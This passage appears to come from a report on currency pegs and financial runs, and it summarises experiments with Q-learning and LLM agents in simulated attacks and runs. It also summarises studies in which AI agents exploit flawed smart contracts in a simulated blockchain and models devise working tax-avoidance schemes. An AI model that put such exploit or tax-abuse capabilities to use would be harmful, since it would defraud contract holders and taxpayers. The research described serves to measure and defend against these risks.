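A government can also defend its peg with borrowed money. Suppose a central bank has $30 billion of reserves and traders could sell $50 billion of its currency. The peg breaks if they sell 60% of that amount. If the cost of attacking is 30% of the gain, traders in the threshold model attack any peg that breaks when 70% or less is sold, so they attack this one and it breaks. A $10 billion credit line raises the required share to 80%, so nobody attacks and the government never has to draw on the credit. A $4 billion line would raise the share to only 68%. Traders would still attack, and the government would lose the extra $4 billion as well.

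Other central banks are the largest source of emergency credit. A swap line lets one central bank borrow another's currency against its own. The Federal Reserve lent more than $500 billion this way at the peak in late 2008, mainly so that foreign banks could repay dollar debts. It chose which central banks to lend to, so most countries with pegs cannot count on these loans.

After the 1997 crisis, China, Japan, South Korea and the ten ASEAN countries set up their own network of swap lines, the Chiang Mai Initiative. SEACEN's *Regional Monetary and Financial Cooperation in Asia* puts its size at $240 billion. China and Japan each contribute $76.8 billion, according to The Vibes' *Japan, China, South Korea, ASEAN enhance regional financial safety net*.

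No member has used the arrangement since it took its present form in 2010, according to AMRO (2026), the research office that supports it. Only a member that needs no more than 40% of its limit can borrow without an IMF programme. A country with a limit of $20 billion could get $8 billion quickly, which is less than the Bank of Thailand sold forward on 14 May 1997 alone. If it needed more, it would probably have to negotiate with the IMF during the attack.

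The members have also only promised this money, so in a regional crisis a government might have to hand over reserves just when its own currency was under attack. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh report in *ASEAN Financial Safety* that finance ministers meeting in May 2026 were working on a fund into which members would pay in advance. This would make the credit more certain, though each member would give up direct control of some of its reserves.

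The IMF offers credit lines that it approves before a crisis. It created the first in 1999 and closed it in 2003. No country had used it, partly because governments feared that applying would look like admitting weakness. This stigma resembles the bad signal in Drazen's model, where raising interest rates reveals low reserves. In 2009 the IMF introduced the Flexible Credit Line, which countries with strong policies can draw on without new conditions. Mexico obtained a line of about $47 billion that year and did not draw on it.

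An unused credit line may have deterred an attack, or nobody may have planned one. AMRO attributes the lack of borrowing in Asia to the region's resilience and to other sources of credit. It notes that no member borrowed from the credit lines that European and Latin American funds opened in 2020 either. Comparing countries also does not show which explanation is right, because the IMF gives its most generous terms to the countries that traders have the least reason to attack.

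Past attacks suggest that the size and certainty of emergency credit both matter. In 1992 the franc's peg survived with almost unlimited German help, while sterling's peg failed without that level of support, though the franc had other advantages too. Thailand's emergency loans in 1997 were smaller than its central bank's existing commitments.

### When a pause helps

Dornbusch compares capital controls in a crisis to a trading halt on a stock exchange, and suggests that a half-hour halt for shares corresponds to about a month of controls for a country. He expects controls to stop a run if they are temporary and come as a surprise. He worries that governments will use the time to avoid reform.

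Whether a pause helps depends on why traders are selling. If they are selling mainly because they expect others to sell, a pause gives the government time to arrange credit or publish figures that change those expectations. If the currency is overvalued or the banks are insolvent, traders will have the same reason to sell when the pause ends. Thailand's controls in 1997 delayed the float but left its finance companies and reserves as weak as before. A pause also has to cover everyone who can sell, and Thailand's controls did not stop local sellers.

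Expecting a pause can itself start a run. Suppose a saver sees a 20% chance that the government will freeze withdrawals tomorrow, and expects to lose 15% if caught. Moving the money out today then saves 3% on average. To persuade the saver to stay one more day, the bank would have to pay interest of about 1,100% a year. The fear can also spread across borders. According to Kaplan and Rodrik, the IMF warned in October 1998 that Malaysia's controls might hurt other emerging economies whose investors feared similar measures.

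Authorities can surprise investors with an unannounced trading pause, but probably only once, since investors will then watch for the next one. A published rule takes effect automatically, but investors can use it to work out when to sell. Fast AI agents would make it harder to choose between the two. If agents sold within seconds, ministers would have no time to meet and agree on a response. An automatic halt could take effect fast enough, but agents that knew its trigger could calculate how close the market was to it and try to sell first.

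## How AI traders behave in simulated attacks and runs

Whether AI agents would rush to sell a weakening currency depends on how they make decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann worked out what would happen if the agents always chose the option with the highest payoff. Other researchers have tested Q-learning and LLM agents in simulated currency attacks, fund runs and bank runs.

### AI investors in the threshold model

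Danielsson and Uthemann adapt Morris and Shin's model to investors who decide whether to run from a financial system. Here θ is the system's resilience, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. Staying costs an investor c, for example in interest on borrowed money, and earns b if there is no crisis. Running costs and earns nothing. As in the currency model, an investor at the switching point θ* thinks any share of runners from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis equals θ*. Staying breaks even when b × θ* = c, so θ* = c/b. If staying costs 40% of what it earns when there is no crisis, every system with a resilience below 0.4 has a crisis.

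AI could change this in three ways. The first is by giving investors more accurate information, which leaves the threshold where it is but makes the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt. Suppose investors' estimates of a system's resilience, θ, can be wrong by up to 0.1. About 15% of them then run from a system with a θ of 0.45, which survives, and 65% run from one with a θ of 0.35, which collapses. If their estimates can be wrong by only 0.01, nobody runs from the stronger system and everybody runs from the weaker one.

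AI investors may also share information. Many firms buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg, and may copy whichever model designs work best. If the AIs' estimates therefore contain the same errors, they could again face two equilibria.

The third change is speed. Suppose a person who tries to run gets out in time with probability p, while an AI investor always does. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold becomes

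θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

The part in square brackets is the average chance of getting out. The results below use c/b = 0.4 and p = 0.5.

| Share of AI investors | Average chance of getting out | Crisis threshold θ* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.4 |

A higher threshold here means more crises. If resilience is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, replacing all human investors with AI doubles the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%. Investors run from stronger systems because other investors' withdrawals now do more damage. Giving human investors faster software would have the same effect. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect fast investors to race one another to withdraw. This formula assumes everyone decides at the same moment, so any effect of racing would be additional.

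They conclude that AI will probably smooth out small disturbances while making rare crises faster and more severe. Their conclusion assumes that AI investors find their best choice as reliably as the investors in an economist's model.

### Two learning traders and a peg

Yang tested that assumption on two Q-learning traders who repeatedly choose whether to attack a currency. θ measures the pressure on the peg and is also the amount a successful attack brings in. Attacking costs 18. When θ is between 0 and 100, the peg breaks only if both traders attack, and each trader's payoff is as follows.

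| | Other trader attacks | Other trader waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | θ − 18 | −18 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Because θ stands for pressure, a higher attack threshold here means fewer attacks. One sentence in the paper's introduction states the opposite, but the results follow the correct relationship.

In the first experiment, θ stayed fixed throughout each session, and the traders learned about it only through their payoffs. After every round, each trader moved its estimate of the chosen action's value 1% of the way towards the payoff it had received. The traders began by choosing at random and did so less often as the session went on. Yang ran 1,000 sessions at each level of θ. The traders rarely settled on attacking when θ was below 36, and almost always did when it was clearly above 36.

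Theory allows either outcome at any θ from 18 to 100, but the sharp switch at 36 probably comes from the early random phase. While the other trader attacks half the time, attacking earns θ/2 − 18 on average, which is positive only when θ is above 36. At θ = 50, both traders initially gain 7 on average from attacking, so they attack more often, and once both always attack they gain 32 each. At θ = 30, they initially lose 3 on average and stop attacking, although attacking together would have earned them 12 each.

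People seem to find this harder. Yang cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023) in which participants made the same choice as each other about 60% of the time, but both chose the risky action in only about 12% of cases. The comparison is rough, because the games differed and Yang's traders could practise for up to three million rounds.

### How the learners compare with people

In a second experiment, θ changed every round, with an average of 50, and each trader saw its own noisy estimate of θ. Szkup and Trevino (2020) had run a very similar experiment with people. The table shows the estimate above which each group attacked.

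| Typical error of the estimate | Theory | Q-learning traders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |

In theory, traders with poor estimates should attack more readily, because a trader who distrusts its own estimate relies more on the average θ of 50, which is well above the cost of attacking. The learners also attacked more readily when their estimates were poor, but the effect was smaller than the theory predicts. People attacked less readily, apparently because poor information made them doubt that the other person would attack.

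Yang concludes that AI traders would cause more crises than people when the fundamentals are uncertain, and fewer when they are clear. The difference is fairly small because θ varies so widely. At the highest level of noise, a trader would attack in about 67% of rounds using the learners' threshold and about 60% using the human threshold.

The conclusion also depends on one setting, the learning rate. When Yang raised it from 1% to 10%, the learners' threshold at the highest level of noise jumped from 26.8 to 63.2, far above the human threshold. Fast learners give their latest results a lot of weight, so a few failed attacks can make them stop attacking.

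Public information also affected people and the learners differently. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared people who each had a private signal with people who all saw the same one. In one version of their game, the shared signal lowered the attack threshold from 41.8 to 37.6, so people attacked more, and their thresholds varied less. In Yang's noisiest setting, a shared signal raised the learners' threshold from 26.8 to 32.4 and doubled its variation between sessions. When the signal was precise, sharing it made little difference to the learners. A central bank that published a rough estimate of its position might therefore discourage these learners from attacking but encourage human traders to attack.

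Yang also showed both traders a number that had nothing to do with θ, and they attacked whatever the number was. They seem to have ignored it, since two traders who attack in every round of this game gain about twice the cost of attacking on average, though Yang interprets their behavior as chasing irrelevant news. Sessions in which each trader saw a different irrelevant number give better evidence of confusion, because some traders learned to attack when their number was low and wait when it was high.

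### Learners that run from sound funds

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem early. Those who redeem get 1 immediately. To pay each of them, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6 that is 1.20, but it falls to 0.79 if the other 29 redeem. Investors should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76, whatever the others do. Between these levels there are two equilibria, as with a peg.

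At first, Q-learning investors behaved much like the traders in the currency game. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. This is the best strategy for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

Anand and colleagues then made staying risky without changing its average payoff. If nobody redeemed, the fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The learners began to run from sound funds, and did so up to a θ of roughly 0.85, even though staying is better at that level no matter what anyone else does.

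If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, or 1.6 on average. These agents had a learning rate of 10%, so each default cuts their estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the 1 they get by redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but the agents play 500,000 rounds. After such a run, an agent redeems every time except when it occasionally stays at random, so it gets little new evidence about staying. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. The agent's withdrawals also lower the payoff for those who stay.

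Further tests support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same, the learners stopped running from funds in which staying was always better. Slower learning delayed the run, but Anand and colleagues doubt that it would prevent one permanently.

### Why the safe action matters

Fast learners attacked a peg less often than slow learners did, but they withdrew their money from a fund when they should have left it in. In both games, they avoided the action that sometimes led to a heavy loss.

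| | Currency attack | Fund run |
|---|---|---|
| Action with a certain payoff | wait | redeem |
| Action that sometimes loses heavily | attack | stay |
| Response to a run of losses | leave the peg alone | take the money out |

With a real peg, a hedge fund takes a risk by selling borrowed baht, while a Thai saver who already holds baht takes a risk by doing nothing. In June 1997 most of the selling came from Thais. Learning programs that managed local savings might therefore bring down a peg that the same programs would not attack if they traded for a hedge fund.

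Learners of this kind are also badly suited to the one-way bet. In the peso trade, the trader loses $0.50 in each month the peg holds and gains $15 if it breaks. If the chance of a break is 5% a month, the trade earns about $0.28 a month on average. If a learner with a 10% learning rate starts with that estimate, five losing months in a row would push it below zero. The chance that the first five months all lose is 77%, so the learner would probably abandon a profitable trade within half a year. An LLM agent that multiplied the payoffs by their probabilities would keep the trade.

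### Language models as fund investors

Anand and colleagues also ran their fund game with 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Each copy read a description of the fund and decided once whether to redeem. The copies redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones. The risk of default hardly affected their decisions because they compared average payoffs. They also correctly calculated how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, which is 20 at θ = 0.6.

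Between the two extremes, the copies disagreed even though they all had the same instructions. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to see that everyone gains by staying. Others redeemed, either because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or because they prepared for the worst. The fund therefore lost only some of its investors, which matches neither equilibrium.

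Private signals solved this problem. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all expected the others to redeem if θ was below some threshold, and their decisions were close to the theoretical prediction. Anand and colleagues wrote in a summary for the European Central Bank that Q-learning investors do not respond to such signals, but the full paper reports that noisy signals made these investors redeem more.

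Anand and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the model reasoned about the game rather than just repeating a known solution. That is less clear for the version with private signals, where in some of its reasoning the model identified the problem as a global game, the economists' name for this kind of model. The prompt had described the signals much as a textbook would, including the distribution of everyone's errors, which real traders don't know. Wording also mattered in the simpler version, where fewer copies redeemed when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning funds.

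### Runs among newer models

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in multi-round simulations. In the bank run simulation, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. They can see the bank's reserves and total deposits but cannot communicate. A deposit of 1 pays 1.114 at the end if the bank survives.

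The bank has little cash and loses money when it sells assets early. It failed in 77% of the runs, even though its starting figures imply that it could cover withdrawals of about 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits and still pay everyone else what it promised. Depositors who remained if it failed at that point would lose about 16%, so withdrawing makes sense for anyone who puts the bank's chance of survival below roughly 60%.

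In another setting, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would mature later. The borrower defaulted in 83% of the simulations, usually before any of its assets had matured. DeepSeek's agents let the borrower default in all five of their simulations, although they saved the bank in all five of their bank simulations. Four other models never saved the bank.

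Part of the fragility may come from the experiment's design. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and a program then used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. A depositor who reports 8% in every round has a 63% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. If all 15 did this, the bank would lose about 9.5 units and probably fail. The prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. These features cannot explain all of the failures, because the average reported probability rose towards 53% during the runs.

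The third setting, a crowdfunding campaign, is closer to a currency attack because the agents gain by taking a risk together. A project needs pledges from at least 14 of 15 investors. A pledge of 1 pays 1.15 if the project goes ahead. If it doesn't, investors get their money back and lose only the interest they could have earned elsewhere. Without communicating, the agents launched the project in 77% of the runs, although Claude's agents never did. This shows that LLM agents can take a risk together when failure costs them little, as it does in an attack on a narrow currency band. Unlike in a currency attack, however, no one in this game was trying to stop them.

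Fu and colleagues also let depositors form a coalition whose members promised to leave their money in the bank, and the simulation enforced these promises. The share of failed banks fell from 77% to 26%. The researchers did not test whether agents would use similar promises to organise an attack.

### False messages

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small amount of coordinated false information could push investors past the point at which they run. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM agents coordinate when some messages are false. In their main setting, five agents announce one after another whether they will join a project that needs three participants. Joining pays 4 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, while staying out pays at least 2. The program secretly reversed some agents' choices, which changed both what the other agents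 saw and what counted towards the result.

When the program reversed the choices of four of the five agents, the project succeeded in only 12% of rounds. Most of this fall was mechanical, because even if all five had chosen to join, only one would have counted as joining. The agents' original choices would have been enough to succeed in 78% of rounds, compared with 97% when the program reversed one agent's choice. False reports therefore made the agents only moderately more cautious.

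The agents' decisions did vary with what they read. Liu and colleagues estimate that an agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to join when all earlier announcements were favourable than when none were. This is a correlation, and the experiment always changed messages and actions together, so the estimate doesn't show what false messages alone would do. Someone spreading rumours about a peg would usually control the messages but not the other traders' orders.

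### Collusion without communication

Economists have more evidence that trading programs can cooperate to earn higher profits. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020), Q-learning agents that set prices for competing firms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied Q-learning traders in a standard model of a financial market, and according to Anand and colleagues, those traders also settled on strategies that earned them more than competition should allow. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that LLM agents also learn to collude on prices. Investigators looking for an agreement in such cases would find no messages between the agents.

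Unlike a currency attack, this kind of collusion requires agents to learn restraint over many rounds, because a firm in a cartel can earn more for a while by undercutting the others. A trader who drops out of an attack that is about to succeed only gives up a profit, so attackers don't need to restrain one another, but they do have to sell at about the same time.

AI traders could still profit from restraint by attacking later. In the earlier example of a central bank running out of reserves, competition makes traders attack as soon as they can do so without a loss. Traders who had learned not to undercut one another could wait another year and buy the last 10 units at a 10% profit. The collusion experiments did not test this.

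### What changes in a real market

Yang's result for two traders may not hold for larger groups. Suppose there are 100 Q-learning traders and 60 of them must attack to break the peg. While they are still choosing at random, about half attack in each round, and an attacker succeeds only about 3.5% of the time. If attacking costs 18, they would soon give up unless a successful attack brought in more than about 500. If 40 attackers were enough, almost every early attempt would succeed. The pegs that large groups of these learners break would therefore mostly be ones that half the group could bring down, even when attacking is very cheap. Morris and Shin's traders, by contrast, would attack nearly any peg if offered a cheap one-way bet. Evidence from a few simple learners could therefore understate the danger from agents that can calculate.

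Yang's game also has no central bank to defend the peg by raising interest rates, borrowing reserves or restricting trading. The peg breaks whenever enough traders attack, so the experiment cannot show how learners would react to a defence, or whether they would learn to profit from one as the funds in Hong Kong tried to do. The Q-learning agents also cannot read the news, and they remember earlier rounds only through their estimates, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what an LLM agent would do.

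The experiments with language models are closer to that case, but one model played every role in each trial. A real market would mix several models with people and older trading programs, and disagreement between models might slow a run or start one. Fu and colleagues tested each combination of model and rules only five times, and the gap between DeepSeek's two sets of results suggests that a model's behaviour in one kind of run doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. The agents decided at the same time or in a fixed order, so none of these experiments tested the effect of speed, which raises the threshold in Danielsson and Uthemann's model.

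The researchers also told the LLM agents which actions they could take and what each would pay. In 1992 and 1997, much of the traders' work was discovering this, from a central banker's hints or from reserves that failed to fall when they should have. An LLM agent that can search documents and run calculations might be especially good at such discovery, but these experiments did not require the agents to do any.

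## AI agents and institutions outside the currency market

Before attacking a peg, traders had to find out how much pressure its defender could withstand. Researchers have tested AI agents on similar investigative tasks in two other areas, tax law and financial contracts written in software. Courts and research archives have received large numbers of documents that people wrote with AI. All these institutions resemble pegs in making a standing offer of some kind, but they differ in whether they share the other three features that made pegs vulnerable: limited resources, a defence that hurts the defender, and attackers who gain by acting together.

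### TerraUSD, a peg run by software

A stablecoin is a digital token with a price pegged to an ordinary currency. TerraUSD, or UST, relied on a rule in its software to stay at one dollar. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, a second token, or do the reverse. If UST fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of LUNA and keep the two cents. The exchange destroyed the UST, and the smaller supply was meant to bring the price back up.

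*Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) points out that the system could never run out of LUNA, because creating it cost nothing. The system still needed people willing to pay for LUNA, though, and those buyers could disappear.

| Price of LUNA | LUNA created to redeem 1 billion UST |
|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million |
| $1 | 1 billion |
| $0.01 | 100 billion |

When people redeemed UST and sold the LUNA they received, the price of LUNA fell, so the next redemption created more LUNA. *SoK* (2025), a survey of stablecoin designs, calls this a "death spiral" and notes that academics had discussed the weakness before the collapse. UST's market value peaked at about $18 billion and LUNA's at over $40 billion, according to *Stablecoins* (2025). LUNA could therefore lose a little over half its value before it was worth less than the UST it backed.

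*Systematization of Knowledge* (2022) describes a lending service called Anchor that paid holders 19.5% a year on their UST, or about 0.05% a day. When the peg broke, UST fell to 13 cents within four days, according to *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022). A saver who expected a fall of that size should have sold as soon as the chance of a collapse the next day exceeded about 1 in 1,600.

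The run took little more than a week. *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem through temporal multilayer graph structure* (2024) reports that heavy selling of LUNA began on 5 May 2022 and that UST slipped to 99 cents on 8 May. The Luna Foundation Guard, which held a reserve to protect the peg, spent over $3 billion of bitcoin, enough to buy back about a sixth of all UST at full price. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) dates the last failed attempt to restore the peg to 11 May. By 12 May, LUNA had lost almost 99% of its value. The software created trillions of LUNA before the operators halted the blockchain on 13 May. *Defending the Peg* (2026) puts the losses at more than $40 billion.

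As with currency pegs, explanations differ over how much to blame the sellers. *Stablecoins* attributes the collapse to a deliberate large sell-off and the excess creation of LUNA. *Defending the Peg* mainly blames the design, which lacked collateral, and says panic selling then made the collapse worse. These accounts are compatible, since a large seller could start a run only because the design allowed one.

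TerraUSD (UST) had all four features of a vulnerable peg. Each redemption of UST weakened LUNA, the token used to pay for the next redemption. Hong Kong's currency board also followed a fixed rule, but under that rule each sale of Hong Kong dollars made them scarcer and more expensive to borrow. Because TerraUSD's published rule fixed the system's response, traders didn't have to guess, as they had in 1992, how much economic pain a government would accept. An LLM agent could have used the rule to calculate how far LUNA could fall before the system could no longer redeem UST at the promised value.

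### Agents that rob smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it to anyone who meets the conditions in its code. If the programmers made a mistake, the code may pay people they didn't mean to pay.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They tested agents built on ten AI models on copies of these contracts, using a simulated blockchain so that no real money was at risk. An agent had up to an hour to find a flaw and write a program that took the money, and each model had eight tries at every contract. They also tested two of the models on newer contracts with no known flaws.

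| Contracts | Number that agents robbed | Simulated gains |
|---|---|---|
| All 405 | 207 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| The 34 robbed after the models' training data ended | 19 (56%) | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaw | 2 | $3,694 |

The models may have read about the older attacks during training, so the 34 later contracts are a better test of what they can discover. But two of those contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. Gains depended mainly on how much money a contract held and showed no clear link to the complexity of its code.

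Only the test on newer contracts shows whether searching for flaws would pay, because every contract in the other tests had a flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5 scanned all 2,849 newer contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each, and would have gained about $1.30 per contract, for a profit of 8 cents each and $218 in all. The amount of text a model has to process for a successful attack fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a scan fell as much, the profit would be about twelve times as large. This is a rough estimate, because the 70% figure covers only successful attacks, while most of the money went on scans that found nothing. Four days after an agent found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

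*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with 12 contracts whose robberies became public after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated gain of $35 million. Gains had doubled every 0.7 months across recent Claude models, but with so few contracts, a model's total can jump if it exploits just one more large contract.

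A few months earlier, Peng, Wu and Zhou's *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) had found much weaker abilities. It tested agents on 22 contracts that attackers had robbed after mid-February 2026. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts to exploit them failed. These agents had to prepare the tokens for an attack themselves, whereas those in Xiao and colleagues' study started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than most real attackers have. Peng and colleagues also tested only models released by February 2026, so their result is probably out of date.

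Like a currency peg, a flawed contract makes a standing offer backed by limited funds. But the first thief to arrive can take everything, so thieves do not gain by acting together. AI agents would race one another, as traders race for the last reserves in Krugman's 1979 model, and would not need to guess whether others will join in. More capable agents therefore make flawed contracts more dangerous even if the agents never coordinate.

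### Courts that must read every case

Courts promise to consider every properly filed case. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that many institutions relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they received. AI removes much of that effort, and the paper lists newspapers, academic journals, lawmakers and employers among those who now receive more than they can handle. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting stories in 2023, when it was getting five times as many as usual, but US federal courts cannot simply stop accepting cases.

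Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases not filed by prisoners. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose quickly after 2023.

| | Before capable chatbots | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases without a lawyer on at least one side | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Number of such cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
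| Entries in the court record during such a case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Complaints containing AI-written text, with or without a lawyer | 0.1% | 18% |

The total number of early entries per court from these cases rose by 158%, because there were more cases and more entries in each. Nearly all the new cases came from plaintiffs. Most were of kinds that depend largely on a clear written account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in plaintiffs without lawyers, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

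Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers another explanation, that the federal government has cut back its enforcement of civil rights and consumer law, leaving people to sue for themselves. The cuts may explain part of the recent rise, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before they were made. The response also criticises the study for relying on a commercial program to detect AI-written text, but that program flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 18%.

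The courts have coped so far. Cases in which one side has no lawyer take about as long as before, and their outcomes have changed little. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63%, up from 60%, and the side without a lawyer won fewer than 1%. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions other data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often.

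Steady waiting times do not show how close the courts are to their limit. In a simple model of a queue with random arrivals, the average delay is proportional to

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose a court can resolve 100 cases a month. If arrivals rise from 80 to 90 a month, the average delay doubles, and at 98 it is ten times as long as at 80. A rise in filings can therefore look harmless until shortly before it overwhelms the court, even if the filers don't know of one another. Capacity is also hard to increase, because Congress sets the number of federal judges and current guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions.

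In Vermont, filings without a lawyer rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. Nearly all the new plaintiffs wanted a judge to make the immigration service decide long-delayed applications. Online guides advised them to draft the complaint with a chatbot and file it in Vermont, where the court had a reputation for speed.

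The guides led many people to the same court, where each new case lengthened the queue for the rest. Traders attacking a peg, by contrast, want others to join them. The plaintiffs were not necessarily abusing the court. Many had waited years for a decision, and a chatbot gave them a cheap way to ask for one. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, has written that AI has "great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The low success rate makes it unclear how much of that promise AI has fulfilled, but a court that rejected all AI-written complaints would also reject valid claims.

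### The limit on research papers

arXiv, the largest online archive of papers that researchers post before journal review, has more freedom than a court to limit what it accepts. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and moderators. From 1 October, arXiv let each person submit no more than two papers a month, as a "stopgap" while it improved its methods of moderation.

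Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions per day rose by only about 1% from September, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed the growth.

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large research groups to get around it by having different co-authors submit. The cap also does little when submissions grow because more people are submitting one or two papers each.

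Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. A researcher who uses AI to finish sound projects faster must now wait to publish them on arXiv. Schneier and Sanders also see a benefit of AI for researchers whose first language is not English, who often had to pay for help with their writing. Like a central bank that raises interest rates to defend a peg, arXiv hurts some of the people it is supposed to serve when it limits submissions.

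### Language models and tax loopholes

Like a currency peg, a tax relief is a standing offer, but it is written in ordinary language, which leaves room for argument. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models could find gaps in US tax law. They assembled 36 known schemes, most from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. For each, they gave a model the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked it to work out the steps.

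A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes proposed by OpenAI's o1-preview would work, along with 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, because the researchers found no earlier description of it in court decisions or official documents.

Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the researchers had already selected the relevant passages from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax rules, so the models had little searching to do. An agent that started with a client's finances and the whole tax code would face a harder problem.

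The models were also poor at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that it no longer worked, then asked newer models whether the changed scheme was legally viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken schemes, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. A taxpayer would therefore still need an expert to tell which schemes work, and many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. By contrast, an agent attacking a copy of a smart contract can run its attack and see at once whether the money arrives.

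In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles tried to give tax planners a similar test. They translated legal rules into a formal model and let simulated agents search it for profitable sequences of actions. The agents found a loophole in one case study. The main obstacle to wider use was translating the rules, which even large language models did not do well enough.

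### When a crowd makes a loophole safer

A taxpayer whose scheme is legal gains the same amount however many others use it. But Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish correct schemes from merely viable ones. A viable scheme has enough legal support that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, even though a court would reject it. Its users hope the tax authority will not examine their returns.

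Suppose such a scheme saves $10,000 in tax and an adviser charges $2,000 for it. If the authority examines the return, the taxpayer owes the $10,000 anyway and has wasted the $2,000 fee. The scheme is therefore worth using if the chance of an examination is below 80%. If the authority can examine 4,000 of these returns a year, the chance falls below 80% once more than 5,000 people use the scheme. Each additional user lowers the others' chance of being examined, so in this case taxpayers do gain by acting together. AI advisers that recommended the same scheme to thousands of clients could push the number of users past 5,000 without any agreement among them.

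But a scheme that many taxpayers use also attracts attention. Once the tax authority recognises the scheme, it can add it to its public list and search for returns that use it. A court ruling against one taxpayer can then undermine the claims of all the others. Legislators can also close the gap, though the new wording may contain other gaps. For example, the new scheme from o1-preview avoids restrictions that Congress had enacted on the type of financial contract it uses.

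### Why one gap is enough

Danielsson and Uthemann describe a "defender's dilemma" in finance. The attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to watch the whole system, so the attacker needs far fewer resources. They expect better AI to make this imbalance worse.

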